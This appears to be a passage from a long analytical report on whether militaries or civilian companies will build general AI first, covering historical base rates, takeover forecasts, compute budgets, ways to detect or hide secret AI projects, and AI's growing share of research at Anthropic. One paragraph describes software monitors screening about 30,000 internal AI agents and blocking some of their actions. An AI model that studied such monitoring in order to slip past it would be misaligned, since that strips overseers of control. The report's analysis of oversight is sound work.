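| Genome and aeroplane both score one | 9.7 | 27.5 | 35% |

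Changing a single case from zero to one moves the result by less than four points, and these results all fall well inside the interval of 11 to 45 per cent. The critic's two examples therefore matter less than the general complaint behind them, because applying a different rule about stages to every case could move the total much further.

### Three technologies, stage by stage

Civilians came up with the idea of the computer. Charles Babbage designed a general-purpose mechanical one in England in the 1830s, and Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in a mathematics paper a century later. At Iowa State College, John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry built a small electronic machine by 1942, but it could only solve systems of equations.

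The first large electronic computers were built for war. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, built Colossus, which helped break German ciphers from early 1944. The US Army paid the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC for calculating artillery tables, but the war ended before it ran, and its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. In the 1950s IBM did a great deal of work on the US Air Force's air-defence network. By the time ordinary offices and households had computers, companies were designing them and private customers were paying for them.

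The internet had a more military start. With Air Force money, Paul Baran at the RAND Corporation worked on a network meant to survive a nuclear attack. It would break messages into small blocks that each found their own route. Donald Davies independently had much the same idea at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, a civilian institution, and wanted it for ordinary computer users. DARPA, then called ARPA, funded and directed the first large network of this kind, the ARPANET, which linked its first four sites in 1969. A private company, Bolt Beranek and Newman, built the computers that passed messages along, and researchers at the four sites connected their own machines. In the 1980s a civilian agency, the National Science Foundation, built a faster research network. It closed that network's main trunk lines in 1995 and left the traffic to companies. The World Wide Web came from CERN,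 a European physics laboratory.

AI's early history resembles the computer's. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a network of nerve cells, and in 1956 the Rockefeller Foundation, a charity, paid for the summer workshop that gave the field its name. Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned to sort simple patterns, at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory with funding from the Office of Naval Research. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence one day.

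From the early 1960s ARPA funded much of American AI research, at first with few conditions. Its Strategic Computing Initiative had specific military goals: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-management system for the Navy. The programme relied heavily on hand-written rules. The systems that people called AGI in 2026 are instead neural networks, which companies trained using a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

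| | Idea | First working version | Mass use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Civilian inventors and academics | British and US armed forces were the customers; the Post Office and a university built it | Companies |
| Internet | A researcher with Air Force funding, and a British civilian laboratory | The Pentagon paid and directed; a company and research institutions built it | Companies, after a civilian agency |
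| AI based on neural networks | Academics | The US Navy paid; a civilian laboratory built it | Companies |

If the three technologies are dated by their ideas, the armed forces get perhaps half the credit for one of them, and if they are dated by mass use, the armed forces get none. If they are dated by their first working versions, the result depends on what "military" means. Armed forces provided the money or the purpose in all three cases, but they built none of the three mainly with their own people. The Pentagon clearly controlled the ARPANET, and the Army had a good deal of say over ENIAC, but the Navy had little say over how Rosenblatt designed the perceptron.

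The same critic of the base-rate study used AI to argue that dating a technology by its inventors leads to absurd results. On that approach, AI would never count as government-controlled, because McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt invented neural networks with what the critic considers minimal government involvement. The US Navy funded Rosenblatt's work on the perceptron, so he is a poor example. But the critic is right that we can infer very little from the origins of neural networks about who will control general AI.

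The three histories support the claim that civilians build the technology first, but they count against the claim that civilians also pay for the first working version. Today's companies are using private money at a stage when their predecessors depended on the Army, the Navy and ARPA. A base rate from the years when the military was the only customer with enough money and patience will therefore tend to overstate the chance of military funding this time. It may still be a fair guide to the chance of government control, since a government can take over a technology it didn't pay for.

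### A different set of cases

Anderson-Samways later built a second set of cases with Delaney for a forecasting workshop. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (2025), they collected 35 technologies that Americans had developed and checked whether the government led each project. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when development started and stopped, and acquired the result for its own use.

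| Kind of technology | Led by the US government |
|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious scientific and engineering goals | 63% |
| Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% |
| Historic AI systems | 23% |

These shares are mostly far above 28 per cent, even though the definition is strict. One reason is that the new list leaves out technologies from abroad. The older data count the automobile as a technology the US government failed to control, although it was invented in Germany and the US government never had the chance to control it. The new list also leaves out the genome project because it was international. The new figures therefore estimate the chance of a government-led project if general AI is American, while the older ones estimate the chance that the US government controls general AI wherever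 it comes from.

The other reason is the new category of megaprojects. Someone who thinks general AI is mainly an enormous construction project will start near 78 per cent, compared with 23 for someone who thinks it is mainly the next AI system. Anderson-Samways and Delaney gave their participants a statistical tool for combining the categories. With all five weighted equally, it produced 59 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 21 to 88, which is so wide that the forecast depends almost entirely on judgment.

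The historic AI systems seem the best guide to who will build general AI, because they involve the same technology and often the same companies. They are a poorer guide to whether governments will take control of it, because no earlier AI system looked important enough for a government to seize. Megaprojects were important enough, but they are also an imperfect guide because many had no private customers, whereas AI companies have millions.

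### What specialists thought in 2009

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a conference on general AI, about the field's future. Eleven worked or studied at universities, and most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations. None of the jobs listed was in the armed forces.

According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, experts estimated how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test were built by an open-source project, the US military or a company seeking profit. In that test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The experts had no shared view of whether a military project would be worse than a commercial one. The researchers did not ask which of the three was likely to be first, so the survey is no evidence for or against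 the civilian-first claim, though it does explain why someone might care about the answer.

Two other results bear on whether a state could build general AI first by spending more. When the researchers asked participants to imagine $100 billion of extra funding ($1 billion in some copies, because of a typing error), their forecasts moved by only a few years. Baum and colleagues found particular scepticism about funding concentrated on a few approaches. Companies have since put far more than $100 billion into AI, much of it into one family of techniques, and have made very rapid progress. The participants probably underestimated the effect of concentrated funding once researchers knew what to spend it on.

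The attendees at the AGI conference also gave 2040 as their median date for a 50% chance of an AI passing the Turing test. That date now looks cautious, even though people who attend such a conference are likely to be more optimistic than other researchers.

### Eleven people and a tenfold speed-up

At the three-hour online workshop in 2025, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a US government-led project would build and acquire the first AI that makes AI research ten times faster. The estimates assumed that Americans would build such a system by 2035. This threshold is narrower than general AI, because a system could speed up AI research that much and still be mediocre at other work, such as law. The experts included people who had worked at the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the government divisions of two AI companies.

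Participants wrote their own estimates, read one another's reasons, looked at the historical cases, argued and then revised their numbers. The final estimates averaged 34 per cent overall, 28 per cent among the forecasters and 40 per cent among the policy experts. Each person also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer of a perfectly rational, fully informed forecaster. The average range ran from 11 to 61 per cent.

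Eight of the 11 participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing the historical data. Participants' first answers predicted their last ones very closely, so the exercise mostly recorded what they already believed.

*The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* also breaks the 34 per cent down by the form a project might take:

| Form | Chance |
|---|---|
| The government coordinates several laboratories | 14% |
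| One company builds the system under a voluntary contract | 9% |
| A government laboratory builds it from start to finish | 4% |
| The government takes over a company's project partway through | 4% |
| The government legally compels a company to build it | 3% |

Participants thought a consortium most likely because officials would not want to favour one of several strong companies. A consortium might also need little money from Congress, though rivalry between the companies could make it hard to run. Government laboratories scored low because they lag far behind in computing power and even further in talent. Taking over a project partway through could be difficult because officials might not realise what a training run was about to produce, and employees might resign in protest.

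Workshop participants put the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, if there was one, at 46 per cent. The main argument for such control was that national security would be the reason for having a project at all. The arguments against it were that the Department of Energy has more supercomputers and that a military project might have to exclude the many foreign researchers at leading laboratories. In the historical cases, the military or intelligence share was 77 per cent, but the researchers had not yet calculated this figure when the workshop met.

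Multiplying 34 per cent by 46 per cent gives about a 16 per cent chance of a project under military or intelligence control. The same calculation with each group's own answers gives about 11 per cent for the forecasters and 21 per cent for the policy experts.

The chance that a military builds the system is smaller still. Only two of the five forms end in a single government laboratory, and their combined chance is 8 per cent. If 46 per cent of those projects were military, the chance that a US military or intelligence laboratory finished the system would be about 4 per cent. Some consortia might also include military laboratories, which would raise this figure, but most of the talent in them would come from companies. The workshop participants were therefore fairly confident that civilians would build the system, but much less confident that civilians would be in charge of it. Their answers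 don't cover a Chinese military project, because the question assumed an American system.

### The odds of a takeover

Public forecasts of a takeover vary. On Metaculus, where people compete to make accurate predictions, 82 forecasters answering *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) put the chance of a takeover of a company or project before 2029 at 20 per cent. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite a 13 per cent Metaculus forecast from the same year for a government project developing "transformative AI". The lower figure makes sense because the government could seize a company that was not about to build anything transformative.

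The odds have been higher on Kalshi, a market where people bet money on events. PredictMarketCap (2026) recorded a 37 per cent chance on 18 March 2026 that the US government would take operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030. Octagon AI later recorded 40 per cent. Few people trade in this market, so a few enthusiasts could be setting the price. The market also allows one more year than the Metaculus question.

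An equity stake would not settle either question. FutureSearch (2026) reported in June that the government was negotiating for a stake in OpenAI, and estimated a 20 per cent chance that the government would own any part of Anthropic by January 2027. A minority shareholder seldom makes half of a company's important decisions, although a government that can also withhold export licences has more influence than its votes alone give it.

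Most of these forecasts are about the US government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* also covers China, and predicts that the decision in both countries will depend on how officials perceive the risks and on whether AI makes a sudden leap. That would make the odds of a government takeover hard to estimate from past trends, since they could stay low for years and then rise within weeks.

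### How much time is left

For the government to control the first general AI, a takeover has to happen before that AI exists. The forecasts above run to the end of 2028 or 2029, but by late 2026 some well-known forecasters thought general AI would come before then.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, revised its forecast dates three times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reported that one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the dates only slightly. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In the AI Futures Project's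 most aggressive model, the chance of so large an effect so soon had been less than 4 per cent.

As a result, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Surpassing top experts this broadly is about as high a bar as anyone sets for general AI short of superintelligence. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

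Others have moved in the same direction, though not always as far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but that many people remain sceptical. A group that changed its mind so much in three months could change it back if the acceleration stalls.

If the November dates are right, a government in early December 2026 that wanted control before the end of 2027 had about 13 months left. The Manhattan Project took three and a half years from the start of its full effort to its first test. A government laboratory starting from nothing would almost certainly be too late, so any government project would have to use what companies already had.

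If the chance of a takeover is the same every year, Metaculus's 20 per cent over the three and a half years from June 2025 to the end of 2028 is about 6 per cent a year. Kalshi's 40 per cent is about 14 per cent a year if it covers a similar length of time from the middle of 2026. The chance of a takeover in the 13 months to the end of 2027 is then roughly 7 per cent using Metaculus's figure or 15 per cent using Kalshi's, well below the headline figures because the period is shorter.

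The chance of a government takeover probably changes over time. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, treats major government intervention as unlikely before a company has an automated research engineer, but predicts that governments will consider extreme moves soon afterwards. If so, most of the risk falls in the last few months before general AI, and an average over several years understates the risk in those months.

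Four of the workshop's participants argued that if the tenfold speed-up came within a few years, the government would be too slow to have a project in place, and three expected it to acquire the system after a company had finished it. Participants also noted that faster AI research is unlikely to get officials' attention, but several thought the government could react quickly to a sudden Chinese advance. Their 34 per cent estimate covered any date up to 2035, so someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's dates should probably choose a lower number for a government project that is in charge from the beginning, and a higher one for the government stepping in once the model exists.

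## Who is building general AI, from 2017 to 2026

A government that took control late would have to start from what companies had built, unless its military already had its own project. In 2017 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to find every AGI project in the world. His paper, *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, listed 45, most of them at universities or companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the search for the same institute in 2020 and listed 72.

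### The surveys of 2017 and 2020

The 2020 team started from the earlier list and from suggestions by its readers. They went through the field's journal and conference proceedings, and searched Google, Google Scholar, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. They counted a project as active if it had shown any public activity in the previous three years, even a blog post. Most of the increase came from searching more thoroughly. Using the new methods, the team identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017.

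The survey covered projects using deep learning, the method behind today's models, only if they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine individually. It included OpenAI and DeepMind, but would have left out a company or armed force that was quietly building larger neural networks without mentioning AGI.

A project counted as having a military connection if an armed force hosted it, funded it or worked with it in any way, even on something other than AGI. Only nine of the 72 projects met this broad test. Six were military-funded projects at American universities, where researchers were mostly building computer models of how the mind works. Two belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had collaborated with China's academy of military medicine. The ninth was Cyc, a project at a Texas company that had worked on terrorism analysis for US defence agencies.

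Nearly all of this was basic research. The main exceptions were Cyc and a company that grew out of Soar, one of the university projects. Their military offerings were tactical and incremental. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. A defence research agency, Singapore's DSO National Laboratories, ran one project on the 2017 list, but the project went quiet after its leader left.

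The count of nine projects with military connections is a minimum. Fitzgerald and colleagues relied on public information and searched mainly in English, which probably matters most for China and Russia. They established that two projects had no military connection, but could not tell for the other 61. They also found six projects that had been active in 2017 before they had any public presence, and guessed that a similar number had no public presence in 2020. Those six later launched websites, so they are a poor guide to how many projects armed forces never intend to reveal. The researchers excluded secret military programmes from their survey.

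Counting projects also gives a hobbyist the same weight as a large company. Thirty of the 72 projects had about five or fewer full-time staff. Only four had roughly 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based efforts to simulate the brain. None of these four was among the nine projects with known military connections. Six years later, DeepMind and OpenAI were still among the leaders, and none of the nine had produced a frontier model.

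### The leading developers in late 2026

As of December 2026, the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest public models. Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns Google DeepMind and can fund it from advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models and have raised money from investors, including Microsoft for OpenAI and Amazon and Google for Anthropic. Meta also has a laboratory, as does SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's xAI. SpaceX launches satellites for the US military, so of these companies it probably has the closest ties to an armed force.

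China's developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these are some months behind the best American models. The best-known developers are Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu. Alibaba is a listed company, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot has taken money from Alibaba. Zhipu has raised some of its money from funds owned by Chinese local governments, so the state owns part of the company but doesn't build its models. Chinese developers have much less income to spend than their American rivals. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

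The leading laboratories also have stronger models they have not released, such as the one OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem. A secret military project would be ahead only if it beat these models as well as the released ones.

### Money and chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. The ranges are wide enough that DeepMind could have been ahead of OpenAI. OpenAI's total had roughly quadrupled in each of the previous two years. In 2025 it used about half of its computing power for research and training, and the rest to serve customers.

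OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. China's share is around 11 per cent, measured by electricity use, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Epoch AI notes that China's share refers to chips sold to companies in China, not chips owned by the Chinese state. Governments outside the United States support "sovereign AI" projects, which made up about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but even these seem to belong mostly to companies.

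The Pentagon wants to own more AI infrastructure. In April 2026, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requested $46 billion for it, and the government would own much of what that money buys. The table compares this request with company spending.

| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About $50 billion | Computing in 2026 |
| AI capital spending in general | Approaching $1 trillion a year | Mainly companies' data centres and chips |
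| Pentagon: AI infrastructure | $46 billion | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Pentagon: "AI-enabled deterrence" | $2.4 billion | Requested for fiscal 2027, details classified |
| Pentagon: AI demonstration projects | $0.5 billion | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Pentagon: drones and defences against them | $53.6 billion | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
| Chinese armed forces: AI | No public total | |

The estimate of nearly $1 trillion comes from Epoch AI. MeriTalk describes the Pentagon's $46 billion for infrastructure as money for a multi-year effort, whereas OpenAI's $50 billion is for one year, so the two figures are less close than they look. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for secure data centres and AI supercomputers, which probably overlaps with the $46 billion.

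Much of the money may never arrive, because all four Pentagon requests in the table belong to a $350 billion package that needs a special budget bill. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, reported in July that leading Republicans on the spending committees doubted there would be one. Lackey works for a company that sells planning software to the military and wants more money for AI software. But Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, also thought Congress was "out of time" to pass the bill, as Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* on 23 November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget, including $9.4 billion for missile defence, but leaves out about $280 billion.

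The largest AI-related item in the Pentagon's request is for drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the budget of a single office for autonomous systems would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year. This fits the claim that armed forces prefer narrow AI they can use soon.

The $46 billion is harder to classify. It would pay for data centres near military headquarters, computers in shipping containers that can go to the front, and a "strategic training core". The core could in principle train a general model from scratch, but it seems more likely to adapt commercial models to military data, because the Pentagon is hurrying to bring commercial models into its operations.

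A military could train a model on secret data that companies lack, but such data is awkward to use. A report that the Pentagon was discussing training language models on secret data drew immediate criticism. Intelligence agencies protect their secrets by letting each analyst see only what the job requires. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), points out that a model trained on everything could reveal the real names of agents in Asia to an analyst who works on Iraq. An agency could train a separate model for each compartment, but then no single model would be trained on all the data.

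### How large a national project could be

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI what the United States could do if it pooled the private sector's chips and spent as large a share of GDP as it did on its biggest past projects. The Manhattan Project's peak share would be about $122 billion a year today. The figure for the Apollo years is higher, at $244 billion, because Berg and Ho count NASA's whole budget.

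They measure training in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. To get from the larger budget to a training run, they assume that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years and that 80 per cent of it goes on hardware. A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second in the first year, which works out at about $45,000 for each H100, and 30 per cent more in each year after that. The hardware can then perform

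0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations a second,

which is about 17 million H100s. The project runs them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips spend a lot of time waiting for data, so they achieve only 40 per cent of their maximum speed, but using less precise numbers doubles the speed. The training run therefore comes to

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

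Berg and Ho also made an estimate from sales. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing on trend and a single project took most of the American share, that project would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. With the same assumptions about speed, that gives roughly 2 × 10²⁹ operations, their headline figure, although they give 3 × 10²⁹ at one point. The headline figure is about 500 times the largest training run known in July 2025 and about 10,000 times GPT-4's.

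The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think a determined government could supply it, since American utilities already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired power in 2027. They are less sure the project could be finished in time, because engineers normally work up to a very large training run through smaller ones, and money does little to shorten that process. A war over Taiwan, which might be the reason for the project, could also cut off the supply of chips.

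AI capital spending is now around four times the project's $244 billion a year, so a government would add more by pooling chips than by spending. At the end of 2025, the five leading American laboratories together used about 3.5 times as much computing power as OpenAI alone, but less than half of the world's AI chips.

If the Pentagon spent 80 per cent of the $46 billion it requested on hardware, it could buy about 800,000 H100s at 2025 prices, or about a million at the prices expected a year later. That is less than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, and the Pentagon would have to put some of the hardware in headquarters and shipping containers rather than use it all for training.

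### The traces of a secret project

A military might already have a project that doesn't appear in any survey or public budget. To match OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, the project would need 1.7 million H100-equivalents and about 1.9 gigawatts of electricity.

Advanced AI chips are easier to trace than most military supplies because very few companies are involved in making them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, a single Dutch company makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Another 1.1 million went to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that about a million would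 still be unaccounted for after more work.

If each of those chips is about as powerful as one H100, a single armed force that had all of them would still have less computing power than OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. A Chinese military project that took every chip traced to China would also have less than Anthropic, although it could add smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Domestic production could not easily make up the difference, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

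Chips also turn electricity into heat, which has to be removed. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and usually has a large array of cooling towers, yet the building can be as small as 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with many of them looks unusual from above. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. A data centre with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and can be cooled by an ordinary air conditioner.

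Construction is also visible in satellite images, though sometimes only for a few months. The company then called xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images with company announcements to follow the construction of Colossus and of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. An armed force would make no such announcements, so an analyst could see the building but would have to guess what was in it.

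Researchers' behavior can also reveal a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he concluded that they were working on a bomb. A similar silence about AI would mean less today, because companies already keep much of their best work to themselves. It would be more suspicious if dozens of well-known researchers left their jobs and did not turn up anywhere else. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals for policing AI agreements, and only two included tracking where researchers work. Spies, leaks and whistleblowers could also expose a project, especially one with thousands of staff.

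### Where a project could hide

A state could probably hide a fairly big data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much, so a state could power such a site without using the public grid. A million H100s would need about 1.3 gigawatts, which is much harder to generate in secret.

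Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the 4 × 10²⁶ used to train Grok 3, the largest known training run as of July 2025. A state could therefore have secretly trained a model with as much compute as the leading models of early 2025. But OpenAI had roughly that many chips at the end of 2023, and 17 times as many by the end of 2025. A hidden project of that size could lead in late 2026 only if its methods were far more efficient than everyone else's.

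The classified $2.4 billion in the Pentagon's request would buy about 43,000 H100s at 2025 prices. That could pay for a serious research programme, but not for enough computing power to put it ahead of the leading companies.

AI development is easier to hide in an ordinary commercial data centre than in a bunker. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. Epoch AI, quoted by 404 Media, says that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre "we may still be in the dark about who uses it". Data centres' arrangements with AI developers are sometimes secret.

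A secret project would be hardest to detect inside an AI company working under a classified contract. A cloud provider would own the chips and pay for the electricity, and the researchers would have normal jobs at a company known for building AI, so none of the listed traces would look unusual. But the company's staff would still be the builders, so such a project would not disprove the claim that civilians will build general AI before militaries.

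An armed force could also steal a finished model, and there would be no training run to detect. It would then be level with the company at the time of the theft, but it would still need chips and researchers to get ahead.

### What absence of evidence is worth

How reassuring it is that nobody has found a secret project depends on how likely they were to find one. Suppose someone starts out believing there is a 10 per cent chance that an armed force has a project of a given kind. If *p* is that starting chance and *d* is the chance that the public would have heard about such a project by now, the chance that it exists, given that nobody has heard of it, is

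*p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).

The values of *d* below are guesses.

| Kind of project | Chance the public would have heard | Chance it exists, if nobody has |
|---|---|---|
| As large as a leading company's, at its own sites | 90% | 1.1% |
| About 100,000 H100s, carefully hidden | 30% | 7.2% |
| Inside a company, under a classified contract | 10% | 9.1% |

The lack of public reports is good evidence against a military rival to OpenAI with its own data centres and staff. It is weak evidence against a smaller project, and almost no evidence against secret work inside a company. A foreign intelligence service could also know about a large project without disclosing it, so *d* is lower for newspaper readers than for governments.

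What armed forces buy is better evidence of what they have than the absence of public reports. In 2024 Microsoft supplied US intelligence agencies with a language model cut off from the internet, and a company executive said it was the first major language model to run that way (Fortune, 2024). The agencies would have had little reason to want it if they already had a better one. In 2026 the Pentagon was still signing contracts for commercial models and arguing with companies about restrictions on what those models would do. A secret office could have a superior model that the rest of the department doesn't know about, but keeping it secret would waste most of the model's military value. This evidence covers only the United States, and there is much less public information about what the Chinese armed forces buy.

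### The search for a counterexample

No military or intelligence body is known or credibly reported to lead civilian laboratories in a general AI capability in 2026. The nearest candidate is Sable Spear, a 2019 operation in which a contractor of the US Defense Intelligence Agency used AI to find connections in data from the internet and the dark web. Fortune (2024) reported that the system also used generative AI to write summaries of evidence for possible criminal cases, three years before ChatGPT came out.

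Summarising text is a fairly general skill, and the agency was clearly an early user. But ChatGPT's release is the wrong comparison, because OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable paragraphs, in February 2019. A private company, Rhombus Power, built the agency's system, so Sable Spear was a case of an intelligence agency using a civilian company's technology before the public did. Rhombus later used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80 per cent certainty. But forecasting an invasion is a narrower task than summarising text, and a single success is weak evidence of a lead.

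DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* describes a secret military effort to use AI to anticipate nuclear missile launches and track mobile launchers in countries such as North Korea. Civilians have no reason to compete at this, so the Pentagon may well have been ahead, but the program used narrow AI. Reporters also found out about the program, even though it was much smaller than a project to build general AI would have to be.

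The most worrying precedent comes from cryptography. Between 1970 and 1974, three mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, worked out how two people can communicate secretly without first sharing a key, a technique now very widely used. Civilian researchers published the same ideas from 1976 onwards, but GCHQ did not make its own work public until 1997. The discovery needed only a few people and some paper, so there were no large facilities for outsiders to detect. An agency could be ahead on an idea about AI in the same way, but it would probably still need a great many chips to turn that idea into a general AI.

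## How AI companies and armed forces combine people with machines

An agency with a secret idea about AI would still have to turn it into a working system, and AI companies now use their own models for much of that kind of work. Version B of the argument from integration predicts that whoever combines people and machines best in research will reach general AI first. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how they combine the two. The Pentagon has published some figures on its own use of AI, but these measure rather different things.

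### Who writes the code

Anthropic told investors in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, the filing also put the daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that engineers merged, or accepted into the company's shared codebase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that output at that time was eight times the 2021 to 2025 average. The two output figures have different baselines, so comparing them does not show how much output rose over the summer.

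These percentages depend heavily on what the company counts. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90 per cent. The research group estimated that Claude wrote about 50 per cent of merged lines. Its share would have been closer to 90 per cent if the count had included all code that was at all useful, even scripts run once and thrown away.

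Even a strict count of code is a poor measure of the speed of research. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the amount of code only up to a limit. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the week coding and half on everything else, and each project needs both in fixed proportions. Instant coding would let the researcher finish at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that the proportions have changed and people write much more code for each idea. Some of the extra code is valuable, because a researcher can try ten versions of an experiment instead of one, but the rise does not amount to eight times as much research. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions in his model.

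### Who leads the research

Anthropic's other figure is more relevant to version B. The company estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that separates work where AI helps a person, work that AI leads and work that AI does alone. By this measure, people and AI collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the research, and AI did none of it fully autonomously.

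Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, which is a weakness. "Leading" a piece of work is also a matter of judgment, and a company about to sell shares has a reason to look advanced. But generous rating would not by itself explain a rise from 1 to 26 per cent in six months, unless the ratings became much more generous over that period.

In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Software screened every action before an agent carried it out. It blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or at least 21,000 actions. People could not have checked that many decisions, so machines do most of the supervising at Anthropic as well as much of the work.

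### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR provided the nearest thing to an outside check. METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training, staffing and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises their finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

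The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
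| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
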